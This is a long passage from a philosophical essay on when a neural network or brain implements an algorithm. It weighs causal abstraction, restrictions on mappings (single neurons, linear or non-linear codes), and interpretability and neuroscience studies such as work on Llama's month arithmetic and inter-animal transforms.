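Geiger and colleagues use the difference between implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour to defend their permissive definition of implementation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a system, it correctly answers every what-if question that it raises about the system, and the matching interventions control the system.
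2. A causal explanation of a fixed behaviour, meaning one exact pairing of inputs with outputs in one system at one time, needs nothing more.
3. Abstraction-under-translation is therefore enough for implementation.
4. We almost always want more than this. We want to predict what the system will do on new inputs, on loosely defined tasks and after further learning.
5. A mapping is a good guide to these things only if the vehicles that carry the algorithm's values are native to how the system works.
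6. So some mappings that show implementation explain very little.

The claim about control is nearly true by definition, as long as the interventions use values that occur on actual inputs. The claim about fixed behaviour relies on the interventionist view of explanation, developed by James Woodward and others. On this view, to explain something causally is to identify what makes a difference to it and say what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward requires only that the manipulations be possible in principle. Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter view, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", that requires manipulations people can actually carry out. Someone who holds the stricter view could reject the theorem's mappings because the interventions may not be feasible.

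The inference to implementation is more doubtful, because it assumes that the conditions for implementing an algorithm are no stricter than those for causally explaining fixed behaviour. Chalmers and Mallah would disagree, since they want the device, not the mapping, to compare A1 with A2. However, the practical reason for rejecting the mapping from the lookup table to M was that an engineer who relied on it would look for the wrong kind of fault. A table with a broken cell is a changed system, so Geiger and colleagues can accept this reason and treat it as a point about explanation. Both sides can then agree about what the table will do when it breaks and disagree only about whether to say that it implements M.

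### Which inputs remain open

Geiger and colleagues point out that we only ever observe a small sample of a system's behaviour. This alone doesn't separate explanation from implementation. Chalmers's strong conditionals cover inputs that nobody has tried, so if a device implements M, its answers on all sixteen inputs follow, even if an engineer has tested only ten. The engineer may be wrong to believe that the device implements M, but if the belief is true, the six other answers need no further explanation. What the conditionals leave open is different:

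| What is new | Does implementing M settle the answer? | What else we need to know |
|---|---|---|
| An untested combination of the four digits | Yes | Nothing |
| Arrows instead of faces | No | How the system takes in the arrows |
| A new task, such as judging only the second pair | No | Whether the rest of the system can use B2 for it |
| The same task after damage or further learning | No | How the change affects the parts |

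We could define a larger algorithm whose inputs include arrows. The conditionals would then cover arrows too, which would make the claim of implementation stronger. But nobody can list in advance every symbol a child might meet. Enlarging the set of inputs also doesn't help with further learning, because learning changes which conditionals are true.

### A child who meets arrows

Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has succeeded at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and who can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child uses M, we should expect success with a pair of shapes followed by a pair of arrows, because the child only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of A3 and A4. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the original test didn't measure the intended competence, and that whatever corresponds to B2 represents sameness only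 within some limited domain.

The example needs one more detail to distinguish M from a list of stored answers. Suppose that perception turns "up" into 1 and "down" into 0 before anything else happens. A lookup table would then succeed with arrows as well, because it would receive the same four digits as before. The difference appears only if the arrows arrive as something new. Let "up" be 2 and "down" be 3. The sixteen-cell table has no cell for 1, 1, 2, 3. But the small network that Geiger and colleagues wired by hand calculates the distance between the numbers in each pair, and it still gives the right answers without any adjustment:

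| Input | First pair | Arrows | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | same | same | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | same | different | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 2, 2 | different | same | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 2, 3 | different | different | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

On binary digits, M is a constructive abstraction of both this network and the table with latches. Only the network can handle the arrows, so knowing that a device implements M on binary digits isn't enough to predict how it will treat them. We also need to know that the network's comparison works for other numbers. This supports the premise about native vehicles. H3 and H4 hold a difference that the network itself calculated, whereas the latches hold only digits, which the mapping has to compare.

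Geiger and colleagues don't define "native". If it only meant "useful for prediction", the premise would be true by definition and wouldn't help in choosing a mapping. They do suggest some independent signs that an algorithm is native. If a simple linear rule can recover a value from the activations, later parts of the system can probably use that value too. They also note that people and neural networks both seem to favour compressed descriptions when they learn, so a compact algorithm for a task may resemble the one that a good learner finds. These are reasons to try simple algorithms and mappings first, but a learner with many other tasks may not find the most compact solution to the task being studied.

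### Whether failure to generalize refutes implementation

A rival view is that a mapping that fails on new inputs never showed implementation. As Geiger and colleagues describe the proposal in Shea's (2007) *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, the vehicles that carry content in a neural network could be something like sets of points in the space of a group of neurons' possible activations. If all matching pairs put a layer into one region of this space and all differing pairs put it into another, a new matching pair that lands in the first region will have the same effect as the familiar ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite Shea for the view that we may attribute representations to a network only if they play a pivotal role in how it generalizes, and suggest that the same condition would presumably apply to claims of implementation.

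An experiment by Sutter and colleagues with sentences about two people shows where this view is right. In their main experiments, the fitting and test sets shared no sentences but could share names. They then fitted translations with one set of names and tested them with a completely different set, using a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters. The untrained model no longer matched the algorithm, but the trained one still did, perfectly under non-linear translations and reasonably well under linear ones.

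The algorithm in this experiment applies to any two names, so the new names were already among its inputs. A mapping that works only for familiar names therefore doesn't show that the model implements the algorithm. This follows from Chalmers's conditionals, without a special rule about generalization. Arrows, however, may not be among the algorithm's inputs. A child who fails with arrows may still have compared the faces, just as a calculator that can't read Roman numerals can still add ordinary ones. Failure on inputs the algorithm doesn't cover limits what the algorithm explains, but it doesn't show that the system never implemented it.

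The results with new names suggest that researchers could restrict mappings by testing how well they generalize, instead of requiring them to be linear. But passing such a test isn't enough to show that a mapping picks out the right algorithm. On the task with three pairs of objects, non-linear translations matched networks to the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues generated the test examples separately from the fitting examples, and each object was a list of four random numbers, so the translations generalized to new objects. New names may be a harder test because each name is a separate item, while new random numbers lie close to numbers already used for fitting.

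Further learning can also make a good mapping obsolete. On the same task, Sutter and colleagues followed networks through ordinary training and tested them for the algorithm that calculates "P and Q" and "Q and R". In the last two layers, the accuracy of linear translations rose and then fell, while non-linear translations stayed close to perfect. They hypothesise that the networks may first have used a simple code for these values and later a non-linear one. If they are right, a mapping that used the network's native vehicles at one stage of training would no longer have picked them out at a later stage, even though the algorithm was the same.

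### Predicting mistakes from internal variables

Geiger and colleagues cite one direct test of whether finding an algorithm in a model helps predict what the model does in unfamiliar conditions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found internal variables in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on ordinary prompts, then used them to predict which of its answers would be wrong after a change that shouldn't affect them. In one task, for example, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The algorithm checks the price against each limit and combines the results, so it shouldn't matter whether the prompt gives prices in dollars or lira. But changing the currency reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, and adding typing errors reduced it to 80%.

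Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Find the coordinates for one of the algorithm's variables, using distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts.
2. Run the model on a changed prompt and record the values of those coordinates.
3. Copy these values into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the outputs are the ones that the algorithm predicts for the copied value.

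If the copied value reliably has the right effect, the model has probably used its usual procedure on the changed prompt, and the method counts its answer as likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own words, and with linear probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

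| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Best probe not guided by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Who received the gift, names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recall of facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
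| Following an instruction, new wording | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of Huang and colleagues' ten settings. Its advantage was large where they knew the algorithm well, as in the task with names, and small on the exam, where subjects from law to algebra share little except the multiple-choice format. Many places in the model's activations predicted correctness on ordinary prompts, but only a few still did when the prompts changed, and these tended to be places where interventions affected the answer. This is good evidence that variables the model uses predict its behaviour on new inputs better than variables that merely correlate with its success.

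The study also supports the distinction between implementing and explaining. On ordinary prompts, mappings with a higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but the relation disappeared as the accuracy approached 1. Some variables in early layers had strong effects under intervention but predicted poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues think the model calculates these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. They suggest choosing the mapping that better predicts the model's behaviour when two mappings score equally well on interventions.

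The method predicts less than the paper's title may suggest. It needs the activations from the model's run on a prompt to assess the answer, so researchers can't use it to work out in advance what the model will do with an unfamiliar prompt. The results show that using the algorithm's variables helps. But because the researchers used only linear translations, the results don't show that these predict better than the contrived non-linear ones in the theorem.

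### Months as numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mapping found on one task in Llama 3.1 8B carries over to others. It compares two algorithms the model might use to find the month six months after August. Language models represent the months as points around a circle, so the model might move halfway round the circle from August to February. Or it might use the algorithm that Goodfire described, which adds 8 and 6 and converts the sum to February. Both give the same answers, but only Goodfire's algorithm computes the intermediate sum, 14.

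To find out which the model uses, Feucht and colleagues copied its internal result from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14. If it had gone round the circle, the copied state should have held February, with no trace of 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers after copying. In the reverse direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into any question about months tended to make the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such copying gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it did so about as often as the model answers correctly without any intervention.

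Much of the model's addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons of this type. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons of this type cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons also mattered for questions worded differently from those used to find them. The researchers used only addition to locate the circles that encode numbers, yet these circles also let them steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, though again only with a strong push.

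This is the best evidence so far for the premise about native vehicles, because a mapping contrived to fit the addition task would be unlikely to work on calculations with months. It also shows that the most compact algorithm for a single task can be a poor guess at what a model implements. Going round a circle of twelve is a compact way to handle months, but a model that can already add can reuse addition for months, weekdays and hours instead of needing a separate method for each.

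Knowing the algorithm also helps to explain the model's mistakes. The model correctly answers 82% of questions that go forward by at most a year, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the year, as in two months after December. The circular algorithm gives no reason to expect more errors there, because December is a point on the circle like any other, but the algorithm that adds first needs an extra conversion when the sum exceeds 12. When the model gave wrong answers, copying its internal result into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for the month twenty months after October. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

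Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that require addition. They didn't ask the model which month comes four months before July, or how many months there are between July and September. The algorithm they found doesn't determine how the model would answer these questions, which are new tasks even though they concern the same months.

### Mistakes and different algorithms

Few trained systems match an algorithm perfectly, so we need to know when a mismatch is a mistake in carrying out that algorithm and when it shows that the system implements a different one. Suppose a device resembles M, but its second comparison wrongly treats 1, 0 as a matching pair. It then gives the wrong answer on four of the sixteen inputs. We could say that the device implements M imperfectly and sometimes misrepresents the second pair as the same. We could also say that it implements another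 algorithm, M′, in which B2 is 1 unless A3 is 0 and A4 is 1. M′ fits the device's behaviour on all sixteen inputs, so on this description the device makes no mistakes.

Geiger and colleagues recognize that their definition favours M′. This is a problem for claims about representation, since many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. If we always changed the algorithm to fit the system, no internal state could be wrong. To allow for mistakes, we must sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits less well. Approximate versions of causal abstraction measure how closely an algorithm fits, but we can't determine from fit alone when to prefer M.

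Egan explains mistakes by comparing abnormal conditions with normal ones. If a drunk person's hand overshoots a cup, the brain may have miscalculated the distance. This counts as a miscalculation because the same system gets the distance right when the person is sober. This comparison works for temporary faults, but not for a device that always treats 1, 0 as a match.

Geiger and colleagues suggest another sign, which is that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. If a child who confuses two expressions improves after being told the right answer, M describes what the child is moving towards. A chip with a permanent fault doesn't tend to correct its wrong answers, though its designer might tend to correct them.

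They also suggest that M may be simpler, and that simpler algorithms may predict better. Simplicity alone doesn't decide between M and M′ when the exceptions are few and unrelated. With 1,000 faces there are a million ordered pairs, and picking out one takes about twenty bits. We need those twenty bits whether we list the pair as a mistake under M or write it into the rules of M′. The two descriptions differ more in their predictions. If M is right, the mistake should disappear with practice and shouldn't affect arrows, whereas M′ gives us no reason to expect it to disappear.

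One mismatch in the Llama study looks like the result of a different algorithm. When Feucht and colleagues copied a sum from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The wrong answers were too high by exactly 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may never need to represent the hundreds digit for sums in questions about months, because those sums are always small. An answer of 114 would be a mistake if the copied state held the number 14, but on this explanation the state holds only the last two digits, which is consistent with 114.

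The wrong months are harder to classify. When the model gives a wrong month, it often has the right sum, so the fault is in the conversion from numbers to months. We can't yet tell whether the model applies the right conversion unreliably or has learned a different one that agrees with the calendar for small sums. The two would produce different answers for sums that nobody has tested, but Feucht and colleagues leave the conversion step for future work.

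## Mapping restrictions for brains and for artificial networks

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the right restrictions on translations may differ greatly between biological and artificial agents, and between sets of tasks. If so, a rule that works well for language models could give the wrong result for a child who has learned the same-or-different task.

Every restriction of this kind assumes something about how a system stores information. Suppose a system has two neurons and must store two digits, p and q:

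| Restriction | A code it allows | How to recover p |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | First neuron = p, second neuron = q | Read the first neuron |
| Linear translations | First neuron = p + q, second neuron = p − q | Add the two neurons and halve the sum |
| Non-linear translations | First neuron = 10p + q, second neuron unused | Drop the last digit of the first neuron |

Each restriction also allows the codes in the rows above it. Restricting the mapping to single neurons assumes that each value has its own neurons. Allowing only linear translations assumes that a weighted sum of neurons recovers each value, so that changing the value moves the activations in a fixed direction. Allowing every non-linear translation assumes almost nothing, which is why Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies. A restriction can be too strict or too loose for the code a system really uses, so the choice depends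 partly on evidence about the codes found in such systems.

### Linear codes and two exceptions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks encode concepts as directions in the space of their activations. In a language model, for example, the step from "queen" to "king" should be roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment, grammar and game playing that found linearly encoded causal variables. They knew of no study that had found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. However, most of the studies they list looked only for linear codes, which weakens this evidence for the hypothesis.

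Some codes that look non-linear become linear when researchers choose a different variable. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a network trained on the board game Othello seemed to encode the colour of each piece non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear code for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, but no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour.

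Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out when training should produce linear codes. They consider objects that are square or round, and red or blue. In the network's activations, the step from round to square among red objects is one vector, and the same step among blue objects is another. Their score, α, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way. For a simple network with two layers and no non-linear units, trained by gradient descent (many small adjustments that each reduce the error), they calculated the exact course of this score. By the end of training it is

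α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy)).

Here νx is the strength of the part of the inputs that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. νy is the same ratio for the answers that the network must give. If both ratios are 1/4, the score is 0.6. If the network must report shape and colour separately, νy is 0 and the score is 1, even if the inputs mix shape and colour.

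The formula also implies that the task affects which values get a linear code. Suppose a network only has to report whether two features match, as B1 does for the first pair in circuit M. The answers then depend only on the combination, so νy grows without limit and α approaches −1, provided the inputs carry some trace of the combination. The direction for one feature reverses whenever the other feature changes, so neither feature has a consistent direction, but the match does. A linear search would therefore find the match but not the separate features.

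Yang and colleagues found that deeper networks produce more linear codes, and that non-linear units weaken these codes. They saw this weakening in Gemma 4, a language model, and DINOv3, an image model. They also report that the linearity score rises along the visual pathway of macaque monkeys, so linear codes are probably not unique to artificial networks.

The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks of different sizes to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Every size learned the task, with at least 95% of sequences correct. The researchers then tried to change individual symbols in the stored sequence, using three assumptions about the code:

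| Assumed code | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, separate directions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, separate directions for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Onion" code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In an onion code, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and its size shows its position, much as the digits of 347 are combined at different scales in one number. When the network starts repeating the sequence, the largest component dominates, so it outputs the first symbol. It then receives that symbol as its next input and removes it from the stored state, which leaves the second symbol as the largest. This code suits the small networks because separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions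 would require 270 directions in a space of 48 or 64 dimensions, whereas the onion code needs only 30.

Csordás and colleagues trained a linear probe and a more powerful non-linear probe to read the whole sequence at once from the 64-unit networks, and both failed. A probe that removed one symbol at a time read the sequence almost perfectly. Researchers can therefore miss a non-linear code even with a flexible probe if the probe doesn't suit the code's structure.

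Onion codes suit sequences that a network retrieves in order, but not memories that it must access in any order. Large language models also store many features in limited space, so Csordás and colleagues suspect that these models might use similar codes, but they didn't test this. The onion intervention also worked in the largest networks, which had linear codes, so its success doesn't show that a network lacks a linear code.

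Circular codes are a milder exception. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circles. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles when adding to days and months. No single direction can represent a position on a circle, so a search would need to give each variable two coordinates instead of one. The translation could still be linear. Anthropic researchers argued in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that features with several dimensions would require little change to existing methods, while truly non-linear codes would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

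The shape of a code doesn't determine which algorithm the system uses either. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it doesn't add months by moving around that circle.

### The case for single neurons

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

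Cammarata, who helped find an early example of superposition, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that people, including Cammarata, misread the evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Some apparent mixtures make sense once we know how the neuron developed during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

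*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested a related model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to another model, which could then distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

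Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

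There is also evidence that a few neurons are not enough. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in prediction error to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that for AlexNet, an older image network, the main directions in which the activations vary give better explanations than neurons do.

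The two sides disagree less about language models than these results suggest. The neurons are hidden units inside the model's layers. Each adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Each neuron therefore corresponds to a direction in that total, so evidence that a neuron has a single function also supports a linear code there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with features extracted by training a second network.

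The recent evidence gives researchers a good reason to try neurons before more complicated translations, but it doesn't justify rejecting an algorithm because its variables don't each match a single neuron. A neuron can have one clear job even when a variable depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and Llama's addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer.

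### Linear regression from models to brains

Neuroscientists use similar mappings to compare brains with artificial networks. In a typical study, they show an animal or a person a set of images, record the brain's responses, and give the same images to a network. They use linear regression to predict each recorded response as a weighted sum of the activations in one of the network's layers. They fit the weights on some of the images and test the predictions on the rest, often correcting the score for noise in the recordings. In decoding studies, they instead predict features of the images from the recordings.

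The best theoretical argument for linear decoding is that it picks out information the rest of the brain could use. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of the signals it receives from many others. If a weighted sum of one area's activity gives the value of B1, a neuron in another area could in principle obtain that value in one step. If the value requires a long calculation, other areas may be unable to use the information even though it is present.

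Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, accept that availability matters but raise three objections to using linearity as the test. Together these imply that a linear restriction can be both too strict and too loose in the same study. Some recordings combine signals from the whole brain, and no single area receives all those signals. Real neurons probably read from only a few others, and in non-linear ways. Linear regression can also use patterns that the brain doesn't. For instance, brain scans of the primary visual cortex contain large-scale biases that reveal a line's orientation, and regression can pick these up instead of the activity of the cells that respond to orientation.

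Ivanova and colleagues argue that the mapping should depend on what researchers want to know:

| Research goal | Suitable mapping |
|---|---|
| Find out whether an area contains some information | Any mapping that predicts new data |
| Simulate experiments accurately | Any mapping that predicts new data |
| Decide which layer of a network an area resembles most | A limited one, because a powerful mapping could turn an early layer into a late one |
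| Describe what individual neurons respond to | A linear one that uses few features for each neuron |
| Judge what later areas could use | A simple one, possibly with some non-linear steps |

They also recommend measuring a mapping's complexity instead of only asking whether it is linear. This could be the number of adjustable parameters, the length of the mapping's shortest description, or the number of examples needed to fit it. Each measure has drawbacks. Counting parameters treats a linear mapping and a more powerful non-linear one as equally complex if they have the same number of parameters, and description length depends on the language used, as it does in Millhouse's simplicity criterion.

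The goals in the table are not equally useful for questions about implementation. The lookup table with latches contains the information that the first two digits match, and an unrestricted decoder would find it. To know whether a brain compares the two objects, we need at least to know whether later areas can use the result. Even a good regression doesn't establish that they do use it, because that takes an intervention.

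### Using one brain to choose the mapping for another

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) derive the restriction by comparing animals with each other. The number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary between people by a factor of up to two, so researchers can't match neurons one-to-one between brains, even when the brains work in the same way. Thobani and colleagues look for the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class. Functions from this class should also map responses between a good brain model and an animal, in both directions.

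They compared several candidates. Soft matching pairs individual neurons but allows for different numbers of them. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. At the flexible end, they used a seven-layer network. A good candidate should predict responses in the same area of another individual, and it should also keep different areas apart. For the second test they used the score

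s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses and those of the same area in other individuals, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a mapping is too strict, it fails to match the same area across individuals, so a is large. If it is too flexible, it makes different areas look alike, so b is small. Both faults lower the score.

They first tested a simulated population made up of copies of a network model of the mouse visual cortex, each trained from a different random starting point. Linear regression did only moderately well in the middle layers because of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. These networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that pushes negative numbers towards 0.

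A small example shows the problem. One network has a unit for each of two signals, x and y, and another network has a unit for x + y:

| x, y | First network's unit for y | Second network's unit for x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 2.13 | 5.01 |
| 3, 1 | 1.31 | 4.02 |
| 3, −1 | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| 3, −2 | 0.13 | 1.31 |

Before the activation function, lowering y by 1 always lowers x + y by 1. After it, lowering y from 2 to 1 lowers the outputs for y and x + y by about 0.8 and 1.0, but lowering y from −1 to −2 lowers them by about 0.2 and 0.8. No fixed weight fits both changes. Thobani and colleagues solve this with a method they call zippering, which undoes the activation function, applies a linear mapping and then applies the function again. Zippering predicted responses about as well as the seven-layer network, which they had trained on a million examples, and it distinguished the layers better.

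They then used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that watched 118 visual stimuli, averaging the responses to each stimulus over 50 trials. An approximate form of zippering predicted the responses best, and soft matching predicted them worst. Ridge regression did best on human brain scans, which covered seven visual areas and 1,000 images. Zippering did not improve on it, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.

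Mapping in both directions also helped to tell models apart. Ridge regression hardly distinguished between several networks when the researchers used them to predict human brain responses. But when they predicted the networks' activations from the brain, it clearly favoured networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other. A mapping from a model to a brain can ignore features of the model that the brain lacks, but a mapping from the brain to the model has to predict them.

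Thobani and colleagues offer an answer to Ivanova and colleagues, since differences between animals don't depend on anyone's research goal. But the estimates still depend on the instrument, which is why mice and humans gave different results. The method also has a problem if individuals use different algorithms. For example, networks that learn addition with wrap-around may use either Clock or Pizza, and a set of functions flexible enough to map accurately between all of them might hide the difference between the two mechanisms. The method works best when we already have reason to think the individuals work in the same way.

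### Full access to a chip

Some of these problems come from limited access to the brain, but better access alone would not solve them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They had a full wiring diagram of the chip's 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the voltage on every wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

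Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games they tested. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that a game may or may not need, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip has only one physical type.

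Removing a part shows whether the chip needs it for a task, but not which value it carries. An interchange intervention would be more informative, because a researcher could copy a register's contents from one run to another and check whether the processor continued with the copied number. But the researcher would first have to hypothesize that a certain group of transistors forms a register. Complete data don't identify the variables of an algorithm, so Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on machines that people already understand.

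### Differences that might justify different restrictions

Brains and artificial networks differ in several ways that could affect the choice of mapping:

| | Brains | Artificial networks | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Usually coarse | Exact changes to any activation | Which mappings researchers can test |
| Noise | In both the neurons and the recordings | Usually little or none | How complex a mapping the data can support |
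| Individuals | No two alike | Exact copies are possible, but retrained networks differ | Whether a mapping carries over to another individual |
| Wiring | Incompletely known for most animals | Fully known | How to describe the system as a causal model |
| Time | Continuous, with no common clock | Usually separate steps | Which algorithms are plausible |
| Learning | Rules only partly known | Usually gradient descent | Which codes to expect |

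Interventions, noise and incomplete wiring diagrams mainly affect what researchers can find out. With 118 stimuli, a neuroscientist has a good statistical reason to avoid a mapping with millions of parameters. This doesn't mean that the brain has a simple code, and a more complex mapping could be reasonable with more data. The simulated population shows that variation between individuals isn't unique to brains.

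Differences in timing and learning have more to do with the systems themselves. An algorithm with separate steps can describe a brain poorly if the exact timing of signals matters, although a causal model can include variables for timing. If brains and artificial networks learn differently, they may also store the same value differently. These are good reasons to expect different mappings, but they don't yet show that each kind of system needs its own definition of implementation.

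### One standard or several

The best reason for a common standard is that people want to compare systems. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers both ask whether a child and a network solve the same-or-different task with the same algorithm. If "implements M" allowed only linear translations for the network but any translation for the child, the child would qualify more easily, and we would learn little about what the two have in common by finding that both implement M.

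Separate standards would also need a clear boundary between the two kinds of system. Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of a chip, with the same wiring as the chip, run on another computer. A similarly detailed simulation of a mouse's brain would be artificial, but it would store information in the same codes as the real brain, so a rule designed for trained language models would suit it poorly. Systems of the same kind can also differ greatly. Csordás and colleagues found linear codes in networks with 512 units and onion codes in networks with 64, although the task and the training method were the same.

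Researchers in both fields also need to guard against false discoveries. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without the necessary statistical correction, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations of networks with random connections. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. This advice also applies to brain scans.

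Defenders of separate standards can reply that a shared rule will misdescribe some systems. Under a linear restriction, we would say that a 64-unit network doesn't store the symbols it has just read, even though it can repeat them. Matching single neurons would make two healthy mice look more different than they are. Ivanova and colleagues could add that researchers who want to predict brain responses have no reason to accept a limit designed for identifying algorithms.

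These objections count against allowing the same set of mappings for every system, but the set could still be chosen by a common rule. One possible rule is to allow a mapping only the kinds of operations that the system's own next step performs when it uses the value. When a small recurrent network repeats a sequence, it removes one symbol at a time, so a mapping for that network may do that too. Where the next step takes a weighted sum, the mapping should be linear. This rule keeps the sound part of the argument from linear readout without assuming that every system reads values in the same way.

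This rule would not permit zippering for reading an algorithm's values from a brain, because later neurons receive firing rates and don't undo the activation function that produced them. Zippering may still be the right way to compare two brains, so the mapping that shows two mice have similar codes need not be the one that shows which algorithm either mouse implements.

The rule is also incomplete because it would let the table with latches count as an implementation of M. The table's next step goes directly from four digits to the stored answer, which is at least as much work as the two comparisons in the mapping to B1 and B2. Requiring equal information as well would exclude the table, but it might also exclude some trained networks. The rule may also be hard to apply to brains, because signals travel in loops and researchers may not be able to say which step comes next.

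## What the mapping restrictions decide about minds

If a researcher comparing a child with a neural network chooses a bad mapping, the comparison will be bad. The choice matters more to anyone who accepts computational sufficiency, because on that view it determines which systems have minds. In Chalmers's version of the thesis, anything that implements an automaton from a certain class has a mind. Narrower versions concern single mental properties, such as being in pain.

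The thesis is a form of computational functionalism, which holds that mental states are defined by their computational roles. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says this is probably the dominant view among computer scientists.

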